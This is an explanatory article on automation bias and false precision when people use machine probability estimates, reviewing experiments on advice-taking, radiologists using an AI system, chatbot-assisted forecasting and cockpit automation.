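# Automation bias and false precision in the use of machine probability estimates

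## What does it mean to defer too much to a machine's probability?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and to discount evidence that contradicts it. False precision means stating or reading a number as more exact than the evidence allows. Both can distort decisions that use a machine's probability, such as a doctor's use of a risk score or a lender's use of a loan default model. AI forecasters, a newer source of such probabilities, usually combine one or more large language models with search tools to estimate how likely a future event is. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by mid-2026 the best of these systems were too close to the best human forecasters to tell apart. People can therefore lose accuracy by ignoring such a system as well as by deferring to it too much, so any charge of over-reliance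 needs a standard for how much reliance would be right.

Suppose an official must decide whether to spend public money on a programme that aims to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. She estimates that it has a 20% chance of success. An AI forecaster gives her 7%, the figure a commercial system returned when Astral Codex Ten asked it much the same question. The programme would cost $60 million and success would be worth $1 billion, so the money is well spent if the chance of success is above 6%.

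She might give the 7% too much weight and drop her own 20% altogether, even though it rested on trial results that the system never found. She might treat the 7% as more exact than it is. The programme has an expected gain of $10 million at 7% and an expected loss of $10 million at 5%, so her decision depends on a difference of two points, and she has no reason yet to think that the system can distinguish 5% from 7%. Or she might check too little, accepting the figure without opening the sources and never noticing that the system answered a question about halving colds, when cutting them by a quarter would have justified some of the spending.

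People often use "trusting the machine too much" to describe several faults that can occur separately. An official may adjust her own estimate by the right amount in response to a machine's estimate of 7%, yet still treat that figure as accurate to the nearest percentage point. Another may read every source and still give the number more influence than its accuracy warrants. A third may check nothing and happen to receive a good forecast, but her habit is still a fault because she would have accepted a bad one just as readily.

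### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 100%. Open Philanthropy, a funder whose staff often make predictions about the grants they approve, favours numbers because vague words about the future lead to misunderstanding, and because people can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

People can score a forecast only if they can check its outcome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on forecasting with language models, calls for questions that specify the exact conditions that decide the outcome, a date, and a source such as a news outlet or an official report. The question about colds needs these details because "half as many colds" could refer to the total number of infections or to the number of people who catch one in a given year. The AI forecaster's answer also included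 a warning that the United States has no routine count of colds across the whole population. A question is resolved when people know its outcome and can score the forecasts on it. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, which is about fourteen years for the colds question.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) defines as the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

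A forecast of 70% is not refuted by a single score of 0.49, bad as that score looks, because an event with a true probability of 70% still fails to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A run of outcomes provides much more evidence. If ten unrelated events each have a true probability of 70%, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen, so a forecaster with that record may simply have had bad luck. With a hundred such events, the chance that fifty or fewer will happen is close to zero.

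Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. The prompt given to models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes it as a match "across all questions you answer". A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards giving high probabilities to the days when it rains and low ones to the days when it doesn't.

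### Measuring how far a person moves

Psychologists who study advice usually ask a person for an estimate, show the person someone else's, and then allow a revision. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who starts at 30%, hears 70% and ends at 60% has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. Zero means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula works for any quantity. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155, for a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. They also express the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, where the weight of advice is the share given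 to the advice.

The average weight that a group gives to advice can mislead, because a mean of 0.5 might come from a group in which everyone split the difference or from one in which half the members copied the advice and half ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore propose a model in which a person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with its own probability, and only those who compromise choose a weight in between.

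The measure also requires the official to make her own estimate first. If she had read the 7% before forming a view, nobody could have told how far it moved her, and she would have had nothing to compare it with when it looked odd.

### How much weight is right

A weight of 0.75 is high, but whether it is too high depends on how accurate the person and the machine are. *Context of advice*, a review of research on advice-taking, applies the same standard to under-use, which occurs when people give advice less than the optimal weight.

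That optimum has a simple formula in the simplest case. Let the error of an estimate be its distance from the probability that someone with all the evidence available at the time would state. Suppose that the person and the machine are each right on average, and that their errors are independent. Write h for the standard deviation of the person's errors, roughly their typical size, and m for the machine's. If the machine gets weight w and the person 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is w²m² + (1 − w)²h². The value of w that makes this smallest is

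best weight on the machine = h² / (h² + m²)

Bates and Granger worked out the optimal weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts.

With h = 20 points and m = 10 points, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. A person at 30% who hears 70% should then end at 62%, so the person who stopped at 60% gave the machine slightly too little weight. Someone who split the difference, with a weight of 0.5, would fall well short of 62%. The typical error is 8.9 points at the best weight and 10 for a person who copies the machine, but 11.2 for one who splits the difference. The person's own estimate should still get a fifth of the weight, even though its errors are twice as large, because they partly cancel the machine's.

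The two error sizes could also be reversed, for example if the official had run cold-vaccine trials for years and the system had seen only press reports. The best weight on the machine would then drop to 0.2, and a weight of 0.5, which was too low before, would be far too high.

Uncorrected bias also lowers the best weight to put on the machine's estimates. In the original example, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.67 if the estimates run 10 points too high on average. Someone who knows about the bias does better to subtract it first and then apply the 0.8 weight.

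Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. An official and an AI forecaster often read the same news stories and expert reports, so that a misleading report pushes both of them the same way. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives the best weight for this case. If r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the formula becomes

best weight on the machine = (h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

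With h = 20 and m = 10 as before, it gives these values:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the machine | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 points |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 9.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 9.6 points |

When the machine is more accurate than the person, shared information is a reason to give the machine more weight. The person's estimate helps only to the extent that its errors cancel the machine's, and shared information tends to push both errors in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.5, the person's estimate adds nothing. At higher correlations, the two estimates share an error that is larger in the person's, so the best estimate is even further from the person's than the machine's is. If the person says 30% and the machine says 70%, for example, giving the machine a weight of 1.18 produces an estimate of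 77%.

If the official's and the system's estimates are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half however correlated their errors are, but averaging reduces the error less as the correlation rises. Two estimates with errors of 10 points average to an error of 7.1 if the errors are independent, and 9.2 if their correlation is 0.7. For the same reason, agreement between correlated estimates is weak confirmation. An official who reads the same articles as the system and also reaches 7% learns little from the match.

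In practice the official doesn't know h, m or r. Brier scores, or a leaderboard based on them, can show her which forecaster is more accurate, but not how far to move toward the machine's probability. Part of every score comes from chance that no forecaster can remove. Subtracting the machine's score from the person's on the same questions cancels that part and leaves, on average, h² − m². In the example, with probabilities written as decimals, the difference is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The difference would also be 0.03 if the person's typical error were 30 points and the machine's about 24.5, but the best weight on the machine's probability would then be only 0.6, assuming independent errors.

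A better method takes resolved questions that both forecasters answered and uses regression to find the weight that would have brought the combined forecast closest to the outcomes, but it needs plenty of data. *Too similar to combine?*, a study of economic forecasts, reports that when two forecasts are about equally accurate and highly correlated, the estimated weights become very unstable and one of them can turn negative. For such conditions, Bates and Granger themselves suggested a cruder rule that weights each forecast by its past accuracy and ignores the correlation, and *Forecast combinations* cites later work in which this rule did better. Both methods estimate the weight from past questions, so it suits a new question only if the errors on that question resemble the errors on the old ones.

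### Names for the errors

*Automation bias* entered the literature in the 1990s through research on pilots and cockpit automation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, from errors of commission, in which they act on its incorrect advice. The official makes an error of omission if she misses a new vaccine trial because the system's summary left it out, and an error of commission if she funds the programme because the system gave 7% when it should have given 2%. The bias lies in letting the output replace a check that the person could have made. Following wrong advice once does not prove bias, because anyone who gives a good but fallible machine its proper weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

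Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore coined the term *algorithm appreciation*, in a paper of that title, for the tendency to follow the same advice more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. They were challenging the received view that people distrust algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had named that distrust *algorithm aversion* a few years earlier. People who show it avoid an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

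Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's, which doesn't establish that either weight is too high. For example, someone who gives a weight of 0.3 to a human adviser and 0.5 to an equally accurate machine shows algorithm appreciation, but if the best weight for each is 0.8, that person gives both too little weight.

*False precision* is an old complaint in measurement and statistics about figures with more digits than the instrument or the sample can support. It applies to people who read a number as much as to those who produce it. Forecasts by people raise the same problem. In March and April 2025 GiveWell, a charity evaluator that also directs funding, asked experts, superforecasters (people selected for exceptional accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and others how far US spending on global health would fall. They predicted cuts of about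 50%, with ranges from 15% to 90%. GiveWell put no substantial weight on any specific figure and concluded that large cuts were plausible. An official who read her 7% the same way would take it to mean that success is unlikely, and would look for better grounds than one percentage point before deciding whether the programme's chance of success is above or below 6%.

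## Do people give algorithmic numbers more weight than they deserve?

On average, people give algorithmic numbers too little weight. In most experiments that allow a comparison with the best weight, people adjusted their estimates toward a machine's number less than they should have, even when they adjusted more than they would have for the same number from a person. But people who adjust too little in most cases can adjust too much in others, as happened when radiologists and an AI system examined the same X-rays.

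### The same number with two labels

In the main experiments for *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label, so any difference in how much weight people gave it had to come from their assumptions about the source. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully credit the advice to either an algorithm or people.

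In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other participants. Before the advice, both groups put the chance that their guess was within ten pounds of the truth at about 71%. Afterwards, this rose to 80% in the algorithm group and 75% in the other.

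Similar gaps appeared in other tasks:

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, online sample | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, university sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the romantic task, participants read a description of a stranger and predicted how attractive and funny that stranger would find someone in a photograph. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the result expected people to favour advice labelled as human by 0.14 on average, but people favoured advice labelled as algorithmic by nearly as much. Of another 52 people in the university sample who chose their adviser before seeing any advice, 39 picked the algorithm over a fellow participant.

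The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg, Minson and Moore told 403 people that they would rank a US state by its number of airline passengers, and asked them in advance whose answer should determine their bonus. In the group choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the model and themselves. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, but participants rated their own future estimate above another participant's, so the drop seems to reflect their high opinion of themselves.

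One experiment included probabilities of world events, like those an AI forecaster gives. It compared 301 people from an online labour market with 70 professionals who worked on US national security. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these events came from a public forecasting tournament. The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled algorithmic, while the professionals gave little weight to advice with either label. When the advice was labelled algorithmic, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online participants'.

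The finding about accuracy is weaker than the one about weights because it rests on only three events. The advice was 20% for Tesla, which fell short of the target, and 54% for Britain, which began to leave. It was 12% for the sanctions, which the United States imposed two days before the deadline. On the Brier scale used here, those forecasts score 0.04, 0.21 and 0.77. Their average of 0.34 is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. That may only have been bad luck, but three outcomes are too few to show that professionals generally lose accuracy by discounting such advice.

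### Comparing the observed weight with the best weight

Logg, Minson and Moore compared the weight people gave to advice with the best weight they could have given it. They asked 671 people for a visual estimate, then gave them advice with a fuller description of its source. Some learned that the advice came from one person chosen at random from 314 earlier participants, and others that it came from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314.

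A randomly chosen person is about as accurate as the participant, so the best weight on that person's advice is 0.5. An average of 314 guesses is far more accurate than a single guess, and if the guesses have independent errors, the best weight on the average is 314/315, or practically 1. A bias that everyone shares, such as a tendency to guess too low, doesn't change this weight because it affects the participant's guess and the average equally.

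Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, but the best weights were 1 and 0.5. They favoured the algorithm, yet fell further short of the best weight for its advice. The difference in avoidable error was even larger. Someone who moves 0.34 of the way toward the algorithm's advice, which was an average, keeps about two thirds of the error peculiar to their own guess, whereas adopting the advice would leave about 6%. Someone who moves 0.24 of the way toward one other person's guess keeps 80%, whereas the best weight would leave 71%.

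This is strong evidence of under-use, but the design could hardly have produced the opposite result. When the best weight is practically 1, people can over-use the advice only by moving their estimates past it. The same is true of the photograph with the nearly perfect answer, where weights of 0.45 and 0.30 were both too low. To detect over-use, an experimenter needs advice whose best weight is well below 1.

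Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, came closer to such a test. Across three experiments, they asked 1,500 participants to count the people in photographs and attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight of advice, and a further 0.04 when the photograph was hard. When each participant received advice from both sources, the preference for the algorithm came almost entirely from the hard photographs.

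In their last experiment, half of the advice was twice the true count. Participants gave this advice less weight, by 11 percentage points when it seemed to come from the crowd and by more than 14 when it seemed to come from the algorithm, so they could partly recognise a bad number. But someone whose own guess is closer to the truth should usually give such advice no weight at all, so any weight these participants still gave it tended to make their answers less accurate.

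Relying more on good advice when a question is hard makes sense, because one's own errors are larger. The extra reliance on an algorithm makes sense only if difficulty reduces the algorithm's accuracy less than it reduces other advisers' accuracy. This may well be true of counting heads in a photograph. For a question about colds in 2040, the official's difficulty is a poor reason to expect the machine to be any more accurate. Bogert and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which difficulty had no effect, or people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder, so the result may depend on the task.

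### What happens after a visible mistake

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper reporting a series of experiments. As *Algorithm appreciation* recounts them, participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Before choosing, they saw how the algorithm had performed, how the human had performed, both or neither. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, although it was more accurate on average than a single participant, and they forgave human mistakes more easily. Later writers often cited the paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, but the control groups, who saw no past performance, either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference.

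It can be rational to trust a machine less after it makes a mistake, because the mistake may be evidence that the machine is less accurate than people thought. The participants erred by lowering their trust in the better forecaster while excusing a worse one. People have many chances to repeat this error with probability forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often seem wrong.

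One person can show every pattern described so far. Suppose she gives a colleague's advice a weight of 0.25 and an unfamiliar algorithm's advice 0.4, when the best weight on the algorithm is 0.8. She shows algorithm appreciation because she favors the algorithm over her colleague, but she still gives it too little weight. If she then sees it make a bad mistake and cuts its weight to 0.15, she has become averse to it, even though one mistake may hardly have changed the weight it deserves. Logg, Minson and Moore measured people before they had seen any results, while Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how seeing results changed people's choices.

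The method of measurement may also affect the result. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback about outcomes made people less willing to use algorithms when they forecast from a set of cues, such as facts about a state, but more willing when they extended a series of past values. They suspected that the results differed because the cue studies had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the studies of past values had asked them to revise a forecast after advice. Because a choice is all or nothing, someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4 when revising might reject it outright when forced to choose, and a small change in trust could then reverse the choice.

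### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

Radiology is a harder test than guessing from photographs, because the experts have knowledge that the machine lacks and the machine is good but fallible. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. For each condition, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the session, might also see the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities, or both. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

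Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each condition for every patient. They counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. The results held up when the researchers defined the correct answers in other ways, for example by using only cases on which the panel was clear.

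The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85, meaning there was an 85% chance that it would give a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Statistically combining the AI's output with the radiologists' own reports raised the score to 0.88, so the reports added useful information, and the radiologists could have improved their accuracy by using the AI's output.

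Seeing the AI's probabilities brought their own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure without it. It hurt when its probability was in the uncertain middle range, or when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent. Someone who combines evidence correctly shouldn't do worse on average with more of it, since she can ignore unhelpful information. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

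They measured those mistakes with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, and the researchers put a weight on each part:

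log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

For a correct reader, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to the evidence she already has. If b is greater than d, she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own evidence. The paper calls this automation bias, a narrower use of the term than in research on checking. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little relative weight, which the paper calls automation neglect.

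To estimate b, the researchers needed to know what the same radiologist would have thought of the same patient without the AI. They had 33 radiologists assess 60 patients four times, with different information each time and at least two weeks between readings to let memories fade. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the readings made without the AI to estimate the correct probability for each combination of radiologist's report and AI output, then compared it with the probability radiologists gave when they also saw the AI output.

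In the model that best fitted the data, d was close to 1 and b was smaller, so the radiologists under-used the AI. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. This second mistake explains the losses. Under-use can't, because a reader who moves in the right direction but stops too soon never passes the correct answer, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it for the better.

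An invented case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Taken alone, the AI's output is nine times as likely if the patient has the disease as if he doesn't. If this were entirely new evidence, it would raise her probability to 50%. But the output mostly reflects the shadow she has already considered, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, for a probability of 14%. She overlooks the overlap and also under-uses the AI, with b at 0.5. She therefore multiplies her odds by 3, the square root of 9, and ends at 25%. Her estimate is now 11 points too high, while without the AI it would have been 4 points too low. If the evidence had been entirely new, the same habits would have left her 25 points too low.

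The official who estimated 20% for the colds programme faces the same problem. If the AI forecaster based its 7% on trial reports she had already read, she should not treat it as a new reason for doubt. This is consistent with the earlier result that shared information can justify giving more weight to the better forecaster. The earlier formula chose a point on the line through two estimates, whereas the radiologists were adding one body of evidence to another and so could count the same evidence twice.

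Simple distrust probably doesn't explain the under-use. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and figures comparing it with doctors. At the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Payments for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, includes a new analysis of the same radiologists' data and also reports automation neglect.

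Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. That conclusion depends on the mistakes being hard to correct. If radiologists combined the evidence properly, many more cases should go to radiologists assisted by the AI.

Behaviour may also change with long use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the tool's positive flags, but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists still ranged from rejecting half of the flags to accepting nearly all of them. The fall could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the tool was, or that they became too ready to agree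 with it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent diagnosis of the scans. Patient mortality did not change, which counts against serious harm but is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

### Advice about future events

The label seems to matter less when people forecast politics and economics. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events and received advice from different sources. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in the second study they liked a mixture of the two best. But these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended mainly on how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the adviser seemed relative to themselves.

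This conflicts with the national security experiment, in which online participants gave algorithmic advice more weight on similar questions. One possible reason is that a label influences people most when they know little else about the advice. In any case, asking officials whether they trust AI forecasters is a poor way to measure how much the forecasts influence them.

Himmelstein and Budescu's participants could also have relied more on the advice. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), a plan for a later study, summarises three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time, whether the advice came from human experts, an algorithm or both. The advice drew on the combined judgement of a crowd and would have improved accuracy on average.

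An eight-month forecasting tournament produced an even lower estimate of machine influence. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasters who could see statistical models' predictions with others who saw only the historical data. One question asked for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on a given day. Forecasters did not have to state an estimate before seeing the model's, so the researchers inferred their prior views from the group without models. They estimated that forecasters gave their own prior view an average weight of 0.86 and the model's prediction 0.14.

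The spread of the forecasts supports that figure. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward a single number, the spread of their forecasts shrinks by that fraction. The variance was 0.073 without the models and 0.052 with them, so the standard deviation was about 16% smaller with the models, which implies a weight of 0.16 on the machine. The calculation assumes the two groups were otherwise alike, and it can't distinguish forecasters who rejected the model from those who ignored it.

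A weight of 0.14 isn't necessarily too low, because simple models of past values often miss the causes of political events. More tellingly, only the best forecasters trusted the models when there was good reason to expect them to do well. Forecasters also tended to rely on models that agreed with what they already believed, and so to ignore models that could have corrected them.

### A good assistant and a deliberately flawed one

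Language models can discuss a question as well as supply a number. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how such conversations affect people's forecasts. In November 2023 they gave 991 online participants six questions to forecast and a chatbot to consult. One group's chatbot was told to reason like a superforecaster, and another's was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past). Both used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. The control group had an older, much weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts.

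The six questions asked for quantities rather than probabilities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December and the number of commercial flights in operation on the last day of the year. All of them resolved in little more than five weeks. To average errors across the questions, the researchers divided each answer's error by the spread of the control group's errors on that question.

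Participants with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and participants with the flawed assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, even though the good assistant itself forecast much more accurately. When asked directly, it came within 20% of the true number of sea arrivals, while the flawed one overshot it by 471%. The good assistant was also closer on each of the other five questions.

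Much of this puzzle is explained by one question, which asked for bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations the bitcoin network performs per second. Many participants seem to have confused this enormous number with the price of a bitcoin, so their answers were far too low. The flawed assistant gave high estimates on all six questions, which helped people correct that error. The median answer to the bitcoin question in its group was about 100,000 times higher than elsewhere. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, and the gap between them became significant. The researchers had not planned to drop the question, so that comparison needs repeating.

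| Error, lower is better | Control | Good assistant | Flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average participant, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group's median answer, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group's median answer, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The gain from the flawed assistant shows that bad advice can be better than no advice when people know very little. Before the researchers trimmed the data, some participants' answers were so extreme that group averages on certain questions differed by a factor of up to a thousand. Someone whose own guess could be wrong by that much would do better to follow even a forecast that is five times too high, and the formula for the best weight would give that forecast nearly all the weight.

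Participants gave no estimate before talking to the flawed assistant, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice. The study does not show that they deferred to the assistant, or that they were right to. They may have copied its numbers, corrected them, or thought harder because they had an assistant to argue with. Schoenegger and colleagues consider the last explanation plausible. The control group also had a chatbot, so the study does not show how any of the groups would have compared with people working alone.

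The table also shows that, without the bitcoin question, the flawed assistant made the average participant more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median answer. When people guess on their own, they make mistakes in different directions, and many of these cancel out in the median. The median doesn't remove a bias that people share because they consulted the same assistant. This comparison was also unplanned, and the result reversed when the researchers kept all six questions. Still, it suggests why an organisation could lose accuracy from advice that helps each of its members.

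Results might differ for probabilities. Nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand about an event whose true chance is near 50%, so a flawed assistant has fewer large errors to correct and is more likely to make good estimates worse. The study is also a poor guide to how much today's systems can help, because GPT-4-Turbo had no search tools and was far weaker than the AI forecasters of 2026. If an AI forecaster becomes more accurate while people give its forecasts the same weight as before, the ideal weight rises and giving too little does more harm to accuracy.

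### The verdict on over-use and under-use

The evidence for under-use is better than the evidence for over-use. People gave a weight of 0.34 to advice that deserved a weight close to 1, and radiologists gave too little relative weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In the forecasting studies, people ignored helpful advice about half the time. Labeling advice as algorithmic raised the weight people gave it in several experiments, but when the advice was good, the increase brought them closer to the best weight.

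Most of these experiments used good advice, however, and most asked people to give their own estimate before they saw the machine's. Having their own number to defend probably made people give the advice less weight. Officials who see the machine's figure first may be more easily influenced, although the tournament forecasters, who did not have to give an estimate first, were not. The averages also combine people who responded very differently. In the first photograph experiment, the weights on algorithmic advice had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants must have ignored the advice almost completely while others came close to copying it. The copiers did well because the advice was nearly perfect. If it had deserved a weight of only one half, they would have been relying on it too much.

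The more general fault may be that people don't adjust their reliance enough to the accuracy of the advice. Suppose the official always gives a machine's forecast a weight of 0.34, so she lowers her estimate from 20% to about 16% after seeing the machine's 7%. If the forecast should get a weight of 0.8, her estimate should have fallen to about 10%, and she overstates the programme's expected gain by about $60 million. If the system used only press reports and its forecast should get a weight of 0.2, she should have stopped at about 17%, and 0.34 is too high.

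## Do people stop checking once a machine has answered?

People check less once a machine has answered, especially when its answer looks certain. The drop was large in some experiments and slight in others. The weight of advice doesn't measure checking, because an official who moves from 20% to 10% after seeing the system's estimate of 7% may have read all of the system's sources or none. To measure checking, researchers have to record what people look at or plant errors that a check would catch.

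### A flight task with reliable gauges

The best-known experiment comes from cockpit research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

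The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and told them the gauges were 100% reliable.

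Each student faced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map contradicted the aid. Only one student made no errors of commission, and 23% made all six.

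The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability, so excessive trust doesn't explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students put both figures at about 82%. They knew that it sometimes failed and still didn't check the gauges often enough to catch the failures. They also didn't obviously use the attention they saved for something else, since they tracked the target no better than the other group. How much people say they trust a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

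The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. For the task as a whole, the scores in the NASA report point the other way:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two accounts are consistent if the abstract refers to the twelve events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the others, so they did better overall if all mistakes matter equally. The aid would do net harm only if a mistake on one of the twelve were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, which is easy to imagine in a real cockpit.

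Skitka offers two explanations for the errors of commission. People may act on an instruction without looking for other information, or they may see the other information and give it too little weight. They can also look at a gauge without registering the reading. Asking people afterwards may not reveal which of these happened. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised cockpits with airline-style automation failures, some pilots wrongly remembered seeing the cues they would have expected. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

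### Why a better machine can mean less effort

Everyone with an aid in the flight task had the same one, but in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the machine's quality. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job, and asked them to judge the candidates only on mathematical ability, for which he had objective measures. Some recruiters worked alone. The rest received recommendations from an AI that was perfect, good or less good, and they knew which type they had. Dell'Acqua recorded how long they spent on each application and what information they found in it.

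Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort than those with worse AI, and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They were also less accurate. Experienced recruiters accounted for these differences, because they were the ones who could improve on the worse AI's advice when they stayed alert.

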